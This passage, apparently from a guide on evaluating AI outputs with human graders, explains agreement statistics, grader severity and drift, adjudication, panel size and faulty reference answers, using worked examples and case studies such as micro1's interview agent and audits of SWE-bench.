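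Three graders audited a sample without seeing one another's verdicts. They marked each label correct, incorrect or uncertain, and also checked 46 records with no fault. Of their 470 verdicts, 98.1% confirmed the label and the other nine were uncertain. Raw agreement on records that several people had reviewed ranged from 90% to 100%, but Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.45 to 1.0 depending on the session. Zuniga and colleagues therefore rely mainly on raw agreement and the spread of verdicts, and treat kappa as a conservative lower bound.

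They are right not to read 0.45 as poor agreement, since a handful of "uncertain" verdicts determined it. Their conclusion that the labels are reliable has weaker support. The graders saw each proposed label before judging it, which makes it easy to agree, and the team does not mention putting any deliberately wrong labels in the audit. Without such labels, the audit cannot show whether the graders would have rejected a wrong one.

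### Why 0.6 is not a general pass mark

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) calls a kappa of at least 0.60 an industry standard for strong agreement, and adds that many texts recommend 0.80. Such figures usually come from bands that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977, which label 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. The bands also don't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

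The agreement needed to meet the same cut-off also depends on the share of answers the graders fail. Two graders who each fail half the answers need to agree on 80% of them to reach 0.6, while two who each fail 6% need to agree on 95.5%.

Kappa can fall between rounds even when the graders' skill stays the same, because it depends on the share of bad answers. Suppose two graders each catch 80% of bad answers and wrongly fail 2% of good ones, with independent errors. When 30% of the answers are bad, the graders agree on 88% of answers and kappa is 0.67. If the assistant improves until only 5% are bad, agreement rises to 95% but kappa falls to 0.52. A manager who required a kappa of at least 0.6 would then send the graders for retraining, although only the assistant's answers had changed.

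A sensible minimum for agreement depends on what the team will do with the grades. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, but the minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. It is more useful for the shop to check whether the graders' disagreements could account for the change it wants to detect.

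### Graders can agree and be wrong

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong if they lack the same information. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop will take back opened earphones, and the assistant says yes, within 30 days. The shop excludes opened earphones for hygiene reasons, but two graders know only the general rule and pass the answer. A third grader, who used to work in the returns department, correctly fails it but is overruled by majority vote.

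Majority voting helps when graders are usually right and make mistakes independently. Three such graders who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. On questions where each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. If all three share a misunderstanding, voting doesn't correct it.

James points out that agreement shows that graders are consistent but doesn't show that they are correct. High agreement can result from an oversimplified rubric, a tight deadline that pushes everyone towards the same shortcut, or a bias shared by a group of similar experts. The only remedy is outside evidence, such as a specialist checking a random sample that includes answers on which the graders agreed.

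### Disagreement that a team should keep

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as an error. They argue that people may differ about whether a reply is rude or a joke is offensive because they have different standards, and that choosing one "correct" label discards information about those differences. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, illustrate this with two comments that receive the same majority label, one by a narrow margin and the other by a wide one, so the label alone doesn't show how much people disagreed.

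Reducing several grades to a majority vote can hide a serious decline across rounds of evaluation. If five people grade each reply for politeness, and every reply drops from five passes in one round to three in a later one, the majority pass rate stays at 100% while the share of individual grades that are passes falls from 100% to 60%.

The objection is much weaker for the earphones, because the shop has a policy and the two graders did not know it. Most rubrics contain both kinds of criterion. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports modest agreement between graders on some criteria and concludes that those judgements were partly ambiguous or subjective. It advises interpreting each criterion separately instead of combining them.

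A team can tell the cases apart by showing the graders the relevant policy, or clarifying the rubric, and having them grade again. If the disagreement disappears, it came from a gap in knowledge or instructions. If people who understand the question still differ, the team should report the split. Low agreement alone doesn't prove that a criterion is subjective, because careless grading produces it too.

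### Double grading and adjudication

In double grading, two people score the same output without seeing each other's grades. The team calculates agreement before any discussion, because settling the disagreements makes the grades match automatically. Either a third person or the two graders together then settle the disagreements, a step called adjudication. *Move Fast and Mend Things* followed this order, with two independent grades, an agreement calculation, and then consensus.

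Adjudication changes the score as well as individual grades. In the shop's easy batch, each grader alone gives a pass rate of 94%. If a fail from either grader counts as a fail, the rate is 90%. If a fail requires both, it is 98%. Adjudicating the eight splits can produce any rate in between. Switching rules could therefore move the score by up to eight points with no change in the assistant.

Rechecking only the fails biases the pass rate upward. If a senior colleague reviews the 30 failed answers in a round of 300 and overturns five, the pass rate rises from 90% to 91.7%, but any bad answers among the 270 passes keep their passing grade. Ordinary adjudication has a similar gap because it covers only the answers graders disagreed on, so it misses mistakes they shared. The adjudicator should therefore also review some answers the graders agreed on, both passes and fails, ideally without knowing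 who gave which grade.

### How many graders each output needs

For an average pass rate, one grade per output is usually the best use of a fixed budget. If a team buys *B* grades and gives each output *K* of them:

variance of the pass rate = (*K* × variance between outputs + variance between grades of the same output) / *B*

The first term grows with *K*, the number of grades per output, because a fixed total of grades then covers fewer outputs. Suppose a team can collect 600 grades, the pass rate is 90%, and two grades of the same answer have a correlation of 0.5. Grading 600 answers once gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, while grading 300 answers twice gives 1.5. The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent from one output to the next. It leaves out the effect of a consistently strict grader, which depends on how many people share the grading.

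A team needs to double-grade some answers to learn how much its graders disagree. If it double-grades 60 random answers a month and the graders agree on 92% of them, it will find about five disagreements. That is too few to estimate kappa reliably, so the team should pool several rounds before calculating it.

More grades are worthwhile when each output's score matters, for instance because the team will reuse it as a reference. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for a single grade on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.571, but the reliability of a panel's average grade was 0.802. The standard formula for averaging independent grades predicts a gain of about that size from three graders.

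Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology recommend far larger panels. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of two models using datasets in which many people had judged the same items, mostly for toxicity or safety. For every dataset, at least one metric gave a reliable comparison with 1,000 grades or fewer, and reaching the smallest sufficient number of grades almost always required more than ten per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten grades per item were too few for many common metrics.

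These results conflict with the one-grade rule less than they appear to. The simulations measure how well a model's responses match those of a crowd, and some of their metrics compare the full spread of opinion, which one grade cannot show. Korn and Welty say that when the goal is to match the majority vote, adding items generally helps more than adding graders. The shop's question about correct answers is closer to that case, but a team measuring offensiveness may well need the larger panels.

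A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), tested whether grades of different items are unrelated even when the same person gave them, as such simulations assume. It used social media comments that people had graded in batches of 20. In one simulation, ignoring the batches made 500 grades look sufficient to detect a deliberately degraded model by its accuracy. Keeping each batch with its own graders raised the requirement to 2,500. Teams should store a grader identifier with every grade, since they can't make this correction without one.

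### Grading designs that give repeatable rankings

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested which designs for human grading of machine translation give the same result when repeated. It used 181 English documents, translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. For each document, three professional translators, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, graded every translation. They marked each error as major or minor, and fixed weights turned the marks into scores. This produced nearly 140,000 graded segments, most a sentence long.

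The team then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these grades under different rules. They measured how often a second study reproduced the direction of every statistically significant difference in the first. The test is demanding because a single reversed pair counts as a failure.

Giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same grader produced the clearest gain. For German, this roughly doubled the chance of a repeatable ranking compared with assigning translations freely. A strict grader then lowers every system's score on that document, so their strictness affects the ranking less. With a fixed number of grades, grading each translation once also gave more repeatable rankings than grading half as many documents twice, as the variance formula suggests.

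Dividing the grading equally made the rankings more repeatable for German, but for Chinese they were more repeatable when a few people did most of the grading. Pairs of Chinese graders agreed less on single documents than pairs of German graders did, with an average rank correlation of 0.29 against 0.40, but agreed more over all the documents they shared, at 0.85 against 0.69. Riley and colleagues attribute the difference between the languages to the noise in single-document grading, and still recommend equal shares, together with training and clear guidelines. All their graders were experienced professionals, and the study examined how the systems ranked, not how good each one was. The shop can apply the main result when it compares two versions of its assistant by having the same grader judge both answers to a question.

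In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues had professional translators grade Japanese translations of 38 English documents. Each document had nine machine translations and one human translation. The graders saw one, two, three or four translations on the screen at a time, marked the errors in each and scored it from 0 to 100.

Showing graders three translations at a time worked best overall. Compared with showing one, the average time per segment fell 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two graders' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Rankings became only slightly more stable. The correlation between a ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it rose from 0.802 to 0.813, and it was lower with two or four translations on screen than with one. The full ranking includes the grades used in the partial one,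 so this correlation is a weaker test of stability than Riley and colleagues' simulated repetitions.

Showing a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, which Zouhar and colleagues consider negligible for ranking systems. Showing translations in pairs instead of alone had a larger effect, raising the scores of the same translations by 5 to 11 points in all ten sets. A team that switched to the faster paired layout between two rounds could easily mistake that increase for an improvement in its system.

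## Strict and lenient graders, and standards that move

Severity is how strictly a grader scores compared with others grading comparable outputs. It differs from random disagreement, but agreement statistics barely distinguish the two. In the shop's easy batch of 100 answers, the two graders disagreed on eight, and each was stricter on four, so the pass rate didn't depend on who did the grading. If the same person had been stricter on all eight, that grader would have passed 90 answers and the other 98. Agreement would still be 92%, and Cohen's kappa would only rise from 0.29 to 0.31.

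Random disagreement averages out as a team grades more answers, but a difference in severity stays the same size. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that graders of very different severity should give the same comment different grades, and that what matters is that each applies their own standard consistently.

### A score with the grader in it

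Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, treat each grade as the sum of three parts:

score = system state + grader severity + noise

The system state is the quality of the system's outputs in that round. Severity is a fixed amount that a grader adds or subtracts, so it is negative for a strict grader. Noise covers the difficulty of the particular output and the grader's slips. For a whole round, this becomes:

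average score = system state + Σ (grader's share of the round × grader's severity) + average noise

Suppose grader A passes 90% of the answers from the shop's assistant and grader B would pass 84% of them. B's severity relative to A is −6 points. In March, A grades everything and the score is 90%. In April, B grades half the answers and the score drops to 90 + 0.5 × (−6) = 87%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Adding six points to B's pass rate before averaging brings the score back to 90%.

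The shop has to estimate those six points. If A and B each grade 150 different answers in April and pass 135 and 126 of them, the gap has a standard error of 3.9 points, so it could be chance. If they both grade the same 150 answers, differences in difficulty cancel. If B then fails 12 answers that A passes and passes 3 that A fails, the gap is again six points, but its standard error is 2.5 points. Both designs use 300 grades, but the shared answers give a more precise estimate of the difference in severity. The shop can also get this estimate from the answers it double-grades each month to measure agreement, once it has pooled several rounds.

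A fixed number of points can't hold at every pass rate. If the assistant improved until A passed 98% of answers, adding six points to B's score would probably take it above 100%. Exam researchers avoid this with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives its formula:

log( *P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁ ) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that the grader gives a score of *k*. θ is the ability of the person taking the test, δ is the difficulty of the task, λ is the grader's severity (positive for a strict grader), and τₖ is the height of the step from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. With only pass and fail, the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a pass. A's pass rate of 90% gives log-odds of 2.20 and B's 84% gives 1.66, a gap of 0.54. If that gap stays constant while A's pass rate rises to 98%, B's rises to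 96.6%, and the difference in pass rates shrinks from 6 percentage points to 1.4.

Researchers have begun to use this model on AI outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, adjust human grades of AI-written summaries for each grader's severity. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, estimates both how harmful each claim could be and how sensitive each grader is to harm. Its graders differed substantially in how much potential harm they had to see before giving a higher harm score.

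### A strict newcomer hides an improvement

Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. Between late March and late August 2026, graders watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored each recording on nine criteria, including latency (the delay before the agent replies), conversation structure and video freezes. The "stability index" is the average of the nine scores, rescaled so that one unit equals one standard deviation, the typical spread between recordings. Graders also gave an overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, most of which were sound and picture being badly out of sync.

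Three people did the grading. Grader A worked on every batch, alone until the batch of 21 May. Grader B joined then and took roughly half of each later batch. Grader C graded 47 recordings in a single batch.

Within the same batches, B scored 0.79 standard deviations below A on the index. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the grader's identity raised that to 16.2%, so scores varied far more with the grader than with the date.

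B's arrival almost exactly cancelled the agent's improvement in the raw index, which rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the index adjusted for severity rose by 0.102 (standard error 0.021). The arithmetic is the same as the shop's. In the batch of 10 August, B graded 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the raw average by 0.34 (0.43 × −0.79 = −0.34). Between 9 May and that date, the adjusted index rose 0.48 and the raw average only 0.13.

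| Monthly trend | Raw | Adjusted for severity | Grader A's scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index (standard deviations) | +0.002 | +0.102 | +0.124 |
| Critical failures (percentage points) | −1.16 | −0.78 | −0.97 |
| Overall impression (standard deviations) | +0.059 | +0.034 | +0.037 |

B was more lenient than A on critical failures, flagging 2.0% of recordings compared with A's 5.0%. The change of staff therefore exaggerated progress on critical failures, whereas it had hidden progress on the index. After adjustment, the decline in critical failures is too small to distinguish from chance, and overall impression shows no clear trend.

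B's severity also varied by criterion. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on latency but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and the two largely agreed on freezes and on whether sound and picture matched. Zhang and Esposito's explanation is that graders differ when they have to judge degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agree when they have to judge whether an event happened. This seems plausible, and it means a single correction for each grader isn't enough. With only that correction, latency would still look worse whenever B did more of the grading, and a team might have its engineers work on the wrong fault.

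### How far to trust the adjusted trend

The adjustment assumes that recordings were assigned to graders regardless of difficulty and that each grader's severity stayed constant. The second assumption holds only roughly. Grader B was stricter in all nine shared batches, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would produce. The gap didn't steadily widen or narrow, so its variation probably distorts individual batches more than it distorts the five-month trend.

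Comparing batches also requires a similar mix of interviews in each, and micro1's mix changed. Software roles grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Of the applicants for jobs posted in April, 79% came through referrals, compared with 44% for jobs posted in August. The recordings include no information about the job or the applicant, so Zhang and Esposito couldn't correct for these changes.

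Because C graded only one batch, the severity result is essentially a comparison of two people. It shows that a gap of 0.79 can occur, but not how large such gaps usually are. The best check on the trend uses A's scores alone, which need no adjustment and rise slightly faster. However, this check assumes that A's standard stayed the same for five months.

Customer complaints provide some independent evidence for the direction of the trend, but little for its size. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. They didn't fall in absolute terms, since the number of interviews was growing, and applicants may also have become more or less willing to complain.

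Esposito is also micro1's chief economist, according to the company's event announcement *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), and micro1 benefits from a finding that its agent improved. In the paper's favour, it reports that critical failures rose to a peak of 6.3% in the spring, and it doesn't credit the grading programme with the improvement. The claim that the agent itself got better needs more caution than the contrast between the raw and adjusted trends, which is simple arithmetic on who graded what.

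### Why graders have to overlap

Suppose grader A grades all of the shop's March answers and passes 90%, and grader B grades all of April's and passes 84%. The assistant may have become worse, B may be stricter than A, or both may have contributed to the six-point drop. No statistical method can separate these explanations using this data, because there is only one measured difference and the size of each effect is unknown.

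Overlap between graders or between months can separate a grader's severity from changes in the system. If A and B both grade random parts of April's answers, they are grading the same system, so the gap between their pass rates estimates the difference in their severity. If A graded in both months, the change in A's pass rate estimates the change in the system. Two graders who never shared a round can still be compared through a third who shared a round with each of them, but the error grows. If A's gap to B and B's gap to C have independent standard errors of 2.5 points each, the gap between A and C has a standard error of 3.5 points.

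Random assignment is essential. If the shop sends refund disputes to B because B knows the refund rules, and those questions are harder, B will pass fewer answers than A even if their standards are the same. The adjustment will then wrongly count the difficulty of the questions as severity on B's part.

Zhang and Esposito advise giving part of every batch to two graders, keeping at least one grader the same across all batches, and estimating each grader's severity within batches before reporting any trend. A team that replaces all its graders at once loses the link to its earlier scores, however carefully it trains the new graders.

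Overlap can't reveal a change in standards that everyone shares. If A and B both become three points stricter in May, the gap between them is still six points and their agreement hardly changes, but the adjusted score falls by three, as if the assistant had become worse. Such shifts can happen for ordinary reasons, such as a team meeting about a customer complaint that makes everyone look harder for the same mistake. The stable gap between micro1's graders therefore doesn't rule out that both slowly became more lenient, as Zhang and Esposito acknowledge.

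### What exam markers' records show

Examination boards have dealt with these problems for decades. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* reviews research on essay marking and reports strong evidence that some markers are substantially stricter or more lenient than others.

Individual markers also change. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the markers of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Their severity and consistency both varied, so it was difficult to predict one year's marking from the last. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* also found drift in a clinical skills exam for US doctors. When researchers estimated corrections for severity once and then applied them for months, the corrections lost much of their value and in some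 cases risked becoming counterproductive. So the shop shouldn't keep adding six points to B's scores because of a comparison made last spring.

Standards can shift within a single session. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners in a practical exam for medical students scored the same filmed performances at different points in the sequence. Those who saw them late gave scores 1.3 points (6.2%) lower than those who saw them early. If a shop's graders always scored routine questions first and refund disputes last, they would score the disputes too low, and shuffling the order prevents this.

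Drift is sometimes negligible, though. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, by the scoring company Measurement Inc., compares three administrations of a large school testing programme. Marking was stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter for short English answers, while essay marking became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. The company was reporting on its own field of business, but the result is believable because opposite shifts partly cancel in a total. A programme that reports each criterion separately would show each shift in full.

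Statisticians have responded with models that let severity vary. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual assumptions that a marker is equally severe towards everyone and that the order of marking has no effect. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* estimates a severity that changes over time. Such models can track one marker who drifts away from the others, but to detect a shift that all markers share, a team needs something whose quality is known not to have changed.

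### Mixing old answers into new rounds

If the shop puts March answers into April's round and they get lower grades than they did in March, the assistant can't be the cause, because the answers haven't changed.

To do this, the shop stores each answer with the customer's question and everything else the grader saw. In April, a script draws a random sample of March's answers, removes the dates and old grades, and mixes them with the new answers so that graders can't tell them apart. Each April grader should get the same share of the old answers as of the new ones. Any change in the old answers' pass rate then reflects the combined effect of new staff and shifting standards. The shop can subtract that change from the raw change between the two months, even if every grader is new.

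Graders should judge the old answers by the returns policy that applied in March. Otherwise, a change in policy will look like a change in severity. It also helps to give people answers they haven't graded before, since they may remember an unusual one. (When the rubric changes on purpose, the comparison needs a different design.)

The main limit is sample size. Suppose the shop regrades all 300 of its March answers, and 18 passes become fails while 9 fails become passes. The pass rate falls from 90% to 87%, but the standard error of that change is 1.7 points, so it could be due to chance. If the shop regraded only 100 answers and grades changed at the same rates, the standard error would be 3.0 points. The shop can therefore detect a large shift from one month's regrading, but it can detect a small one only if the shift persists and it pools several months of results.

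### Why equal numbers of old passes and fails mislead

A team might want to regrade equal numbers of old passes and old fails, because a random sample contains few fails. But a balanced sample can make standards appear to have drifted when they haven't.

Suppose the shop's standards haven't changed, but its graders are imperfect. On regrading, 95% of old passes pass again, and 45% of old fails now pass because some of the original fails were harsh or mistaken. If the shop regrades 100 of each, 95 + 45 = 140 of the 200 answers pass. The pass rate rises from 50% to 70%, so the graders seem to have become much more lenient. If the shop instead regrades 180 old passes and 20 old fails, matching the original 90% pass rate, 171 + 9 = 180 pass, which is still 90%.

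Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) studied this problem at ETS, a US testing organisation, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. In one example, the same pattern of regrading looks like no drift, greater leniency or greater strictness, depending only on how many responses with each original grade are selected. In a large simulation, the standard paired test falsely indicated drift far too often when the sample held equal numbers of each original grade. Sampling in proportion to the original grades kept these false alarms under control.

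A team that needs more old fails can select extra ones, then weight the passes and fails by their original shares. This gives the right answer, 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. However, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, warn that although weighting corrects the estimate, the usual significance tests may not be valid.

Donoghue and Sgammato solve this with double grades from the original round. If a second grader in March also passed 45% of the answers that the first grader failed, April's 45% is not evidence of drift. They make this comparison separately for each old grade and then combine the results. In the simulation, the average false-alarm rate was about 2% or lower however they selected the responses. A team that double-grades part of each round already has the data for this method.

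Comparing new grades with old ones shows only whether graders' standards have changed, so graders who have been wrong from the start will look stable. Testing companies therefore also use responses that experts have scored in advance. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* calls these "validity responses" and describes mixing them into markers' ordinary work to compare each marker with the experts. For the shop, 20 or 30 answers checked by the returns department would serve the same purpose.

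### Hidden repeats and a study without drift

Some label changes come only from graders' inconsistency. A team can measure how much by showing graders the same item twice within a short period, without telling them it is a repeat.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used repeated items in their study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two experienced researchers, both on the team, labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled. In each of two batches, each grader saw 40 early items again later, under new identifiers. One grader gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and the other to 67 (84%).

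These rates are low partly because the instructions defined "annoying" as whatever annoyed the grader. Graders checking return periods for a shop should be more consistent. But if graders change a fifth of their labels within a week, a similar share of changes after six months isn't evidence of drift. Drift would appear as changes that mostly go in one direction.

In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, one grader's standard seems to have moved. This grader found 11.5% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labelled later, and reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. The other grader's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0% on the same two sets, so the first grader's rise probably wasn't due to a more annoying second set. The researchers had shuffled old and new papers together, so a changing standard should have affected both about equally, making the comparison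 between them more reliable than either rate alone. A monthly programme grades March's answers before April's exist, but it can get some of the same protection by mixing archived answers into April's round.

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, found no drift among 37 people who made 11,886 attempts to follow written directions through simulated buildings. Average performance stayed flat as they gained experience, including on directions that the team had deliberately corrupted. But the team measured how well people followed a route, and people can keep doing that equally well while becoming stricter about what counts as good directions. The result is therefore reassuring for evaluations in which people carry out a task, but has little bearing on how severely people grade.

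### Criteria drift

Grading can also change what a grader looks for. Suppose the shop's rubric requires a reply to address the customer's question. After grading 50 replies, a grader notices that many give the 30-day limit without saying when the 30 days begin, and starts failing replies with that gap. Earlier replies with the same gap have already passed. The grader has added a criterion without becoming stricter in general.

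In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed practitioners grading language-model outputs. They found that people need criteria to grade, but work out some of those criteria only by grading, which they named "criteria drift". A rubric written entirely in advance will therefore usually be incomplete.

At micro1, graders also scored a test version of the agent that applicants never used, and one person did almost all of that grading. The average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in the four weeks before a decline to 3.9 at its lowest point, while scores on the nine criteria barely moved. Zhang and Esposito conclude that the grader had seen a problem that the rubric didn't cover, which is a good reason to keep an overall impression on the form. The engineers were experimenting with ways to reconnect dropped calls at the time, so a real fault is likely.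 But with almost all the scores coming from one grader, and no archived recordings graded alongside the new ones, a change in that person's expectations could have contributed.

A new criterion is often an improvement, since customers need to know when their 30 days begin. The shop shouldn't tell the grader to ignore it, but it also shouldn't let one person start applying it at the fifty-first answer. A practice batch before each round brings out many such questions early. If one arises later, the grader can note it and keep using the existing rubric until the round ends. The team can then decide whether to adopt the criterion, write it down with a date, and regrade some earlier answers to see how much it changes the score.

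## Reference answers and how to correct them

Careful graders with steady standards still produce a wrong score if they grade against wrong reference answers, such as the shop's outdated returns entry.

A reference answer usually comes from one of four sources. A program can compute it, or test whether an output works. Someone can copy it from an authoritative document, such as a policy page. Experts can agree on it. Or the team can wait for an outcome, such as whether a repair fixed the appliance. The table gives examples of how each can go wrong.

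| Source | Wrong from the start | Several valid answers | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation or test | The refund formula leaves out the delivery charge | The check accepts "£12.50" but rejects "12 pounds 50" | The tax rate changes |
| Authoritative document | Someone copies the return period for the wrong product | The policy allows a refund or an exchange, and the entry lists only the refund | The shop shortens the return period |
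| Expert consensus | The experts share a mistaken belief about a warranty | Two ways of descaling a kettle work equally well | The manufacturer revises its advice |
| Later outcome | A technician records the wrong fault | Replacing either of two parts would have worked | The kettle fails again a week after the shop records it as repaired |

Even computed checks depend on a person deciding what they should check for. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks that AI agents had carried out on four benchmarks. In one task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, the total for the two remaining bookings ($402 and $306). It failed because the check looked for 1,628, which included flights the customer was cancelling.

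People also make mistakes when they copy from documents. Mingtian Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected a test of questions about long documents. One reference answer gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the answer needed a minus sign. Another question asked for a company's "total debt", but its filing listed short-term borrowings, long-term debt and leases separately, so several totals were defensible. The reference answer gave only one.

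Experts can disagree even about what is in a photograph. Two teams have rechecked the labels on 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. Guo (2026) compared their work in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and found that the teams agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. One team judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong, and the other judged 15.7% wrong.

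Recorded outcomes depend on how someone filled in a form. *The record is part of the task* (2026) tests programs that sort maintenance and safety reports into categories, using the recorded outcome as the reference. When a program disagreed with the record, the program was wrong in only a minority of cases. In one report, a unit needed a new power-supply card, but the list of categories had no entry for that part, so no available answer was correct.

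### Answers that go out of date

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers in five popular tests of factual knowledge, released between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, such as which country has the most people, and a search program to look up the current answers in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to those questions no longer matched what the search found.

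Those are shares of the time-sensitive questions, which make up only 2% to 20% of each test. Multiplying the two shares shows that outdated answers affect about 0.8% of all questions in TriviaQA and 7.2% in TruthfulQA, with two other tests in between.

The 64% figure is for the fifth test, BoolQ, and is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, including 17% of all the time-sensitive questions where that answer was marked wrong. On the other 61%, its answer matched both the search result and the reference, so those references must still have been current, and at most 39% could be out of date. The search was also imperfect. People judged about 90% of a sample of its answers correct.

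Across the five tests, GPT-4o-mini lost marks for giving the correct current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. Weaker models mostly lost fewer marks this way, because they knew fewer of the current answers. Outdated reference answers therefore penalise better-informed systems more, so an update that improves a shop's assistant can lower its score.

Some reference answers change daily. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of agents that look up financial data, recalculates its reference answers for each date. It also compared the answers from 14 September with those of later days, and four of the 14 September answers failed the comparison on the 15th but passed it on the 16th. Each output therefore needs a timestamp, and graders need the reference answer that applied at that time.

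A shop can avoid some of these errors by giving every reference answer a date for its next check. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) classifies questions by how often their answers are likely to change and by whether that rate is steady. On that basis, a shop might check promotional prices weekly and a kettle's voltage almost never. When a policy changes, the shop should also immediately check every answer that relies on it.

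### Coding tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code as it was before the repair. Its fix must pass tests that the model cannot see, so these tests serve as the reference answer. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and filtering out the faulty ones.

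Many faulty tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, selected because OpenAI's older model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

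In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

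The figure of 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark:

faulty share of the audited tasks = 82 / 138 = 59.4%

known faulty share of the whole set = 82 / 500 = 16.4%

The 59.4% rate would apply to the whole set only if the 362 unaudited tasks were faulty just as often. That is very unlikely for tests that reject correct fixes, because such tests cause failures and OpenAI selected tasks with frequent failures to audit. The 16.4% is a minimum because the audit did not examine the other 362 tasks.

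In the same post, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, in which an automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither figure includes any faults among the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

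The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Such tests let unfinished work pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had raised this problem the day after OpenAI's original recommendation. It audited 100 random tasks and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another project had once programmed "is not one of" to behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests still required that mistake. The post relies on an AI model's reading of the tasks, so it is better evidence that such faults exist than of how common they are.

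### Why checking only failures misleads

A wrong reference answer can cause a correct output to fail, or a wrong output with the same mistake to pass. Rechecking only the failures misses those wrong passes and biases the score upward. The same bias occurs when a team rechecks its graders' work only on failed outputs.

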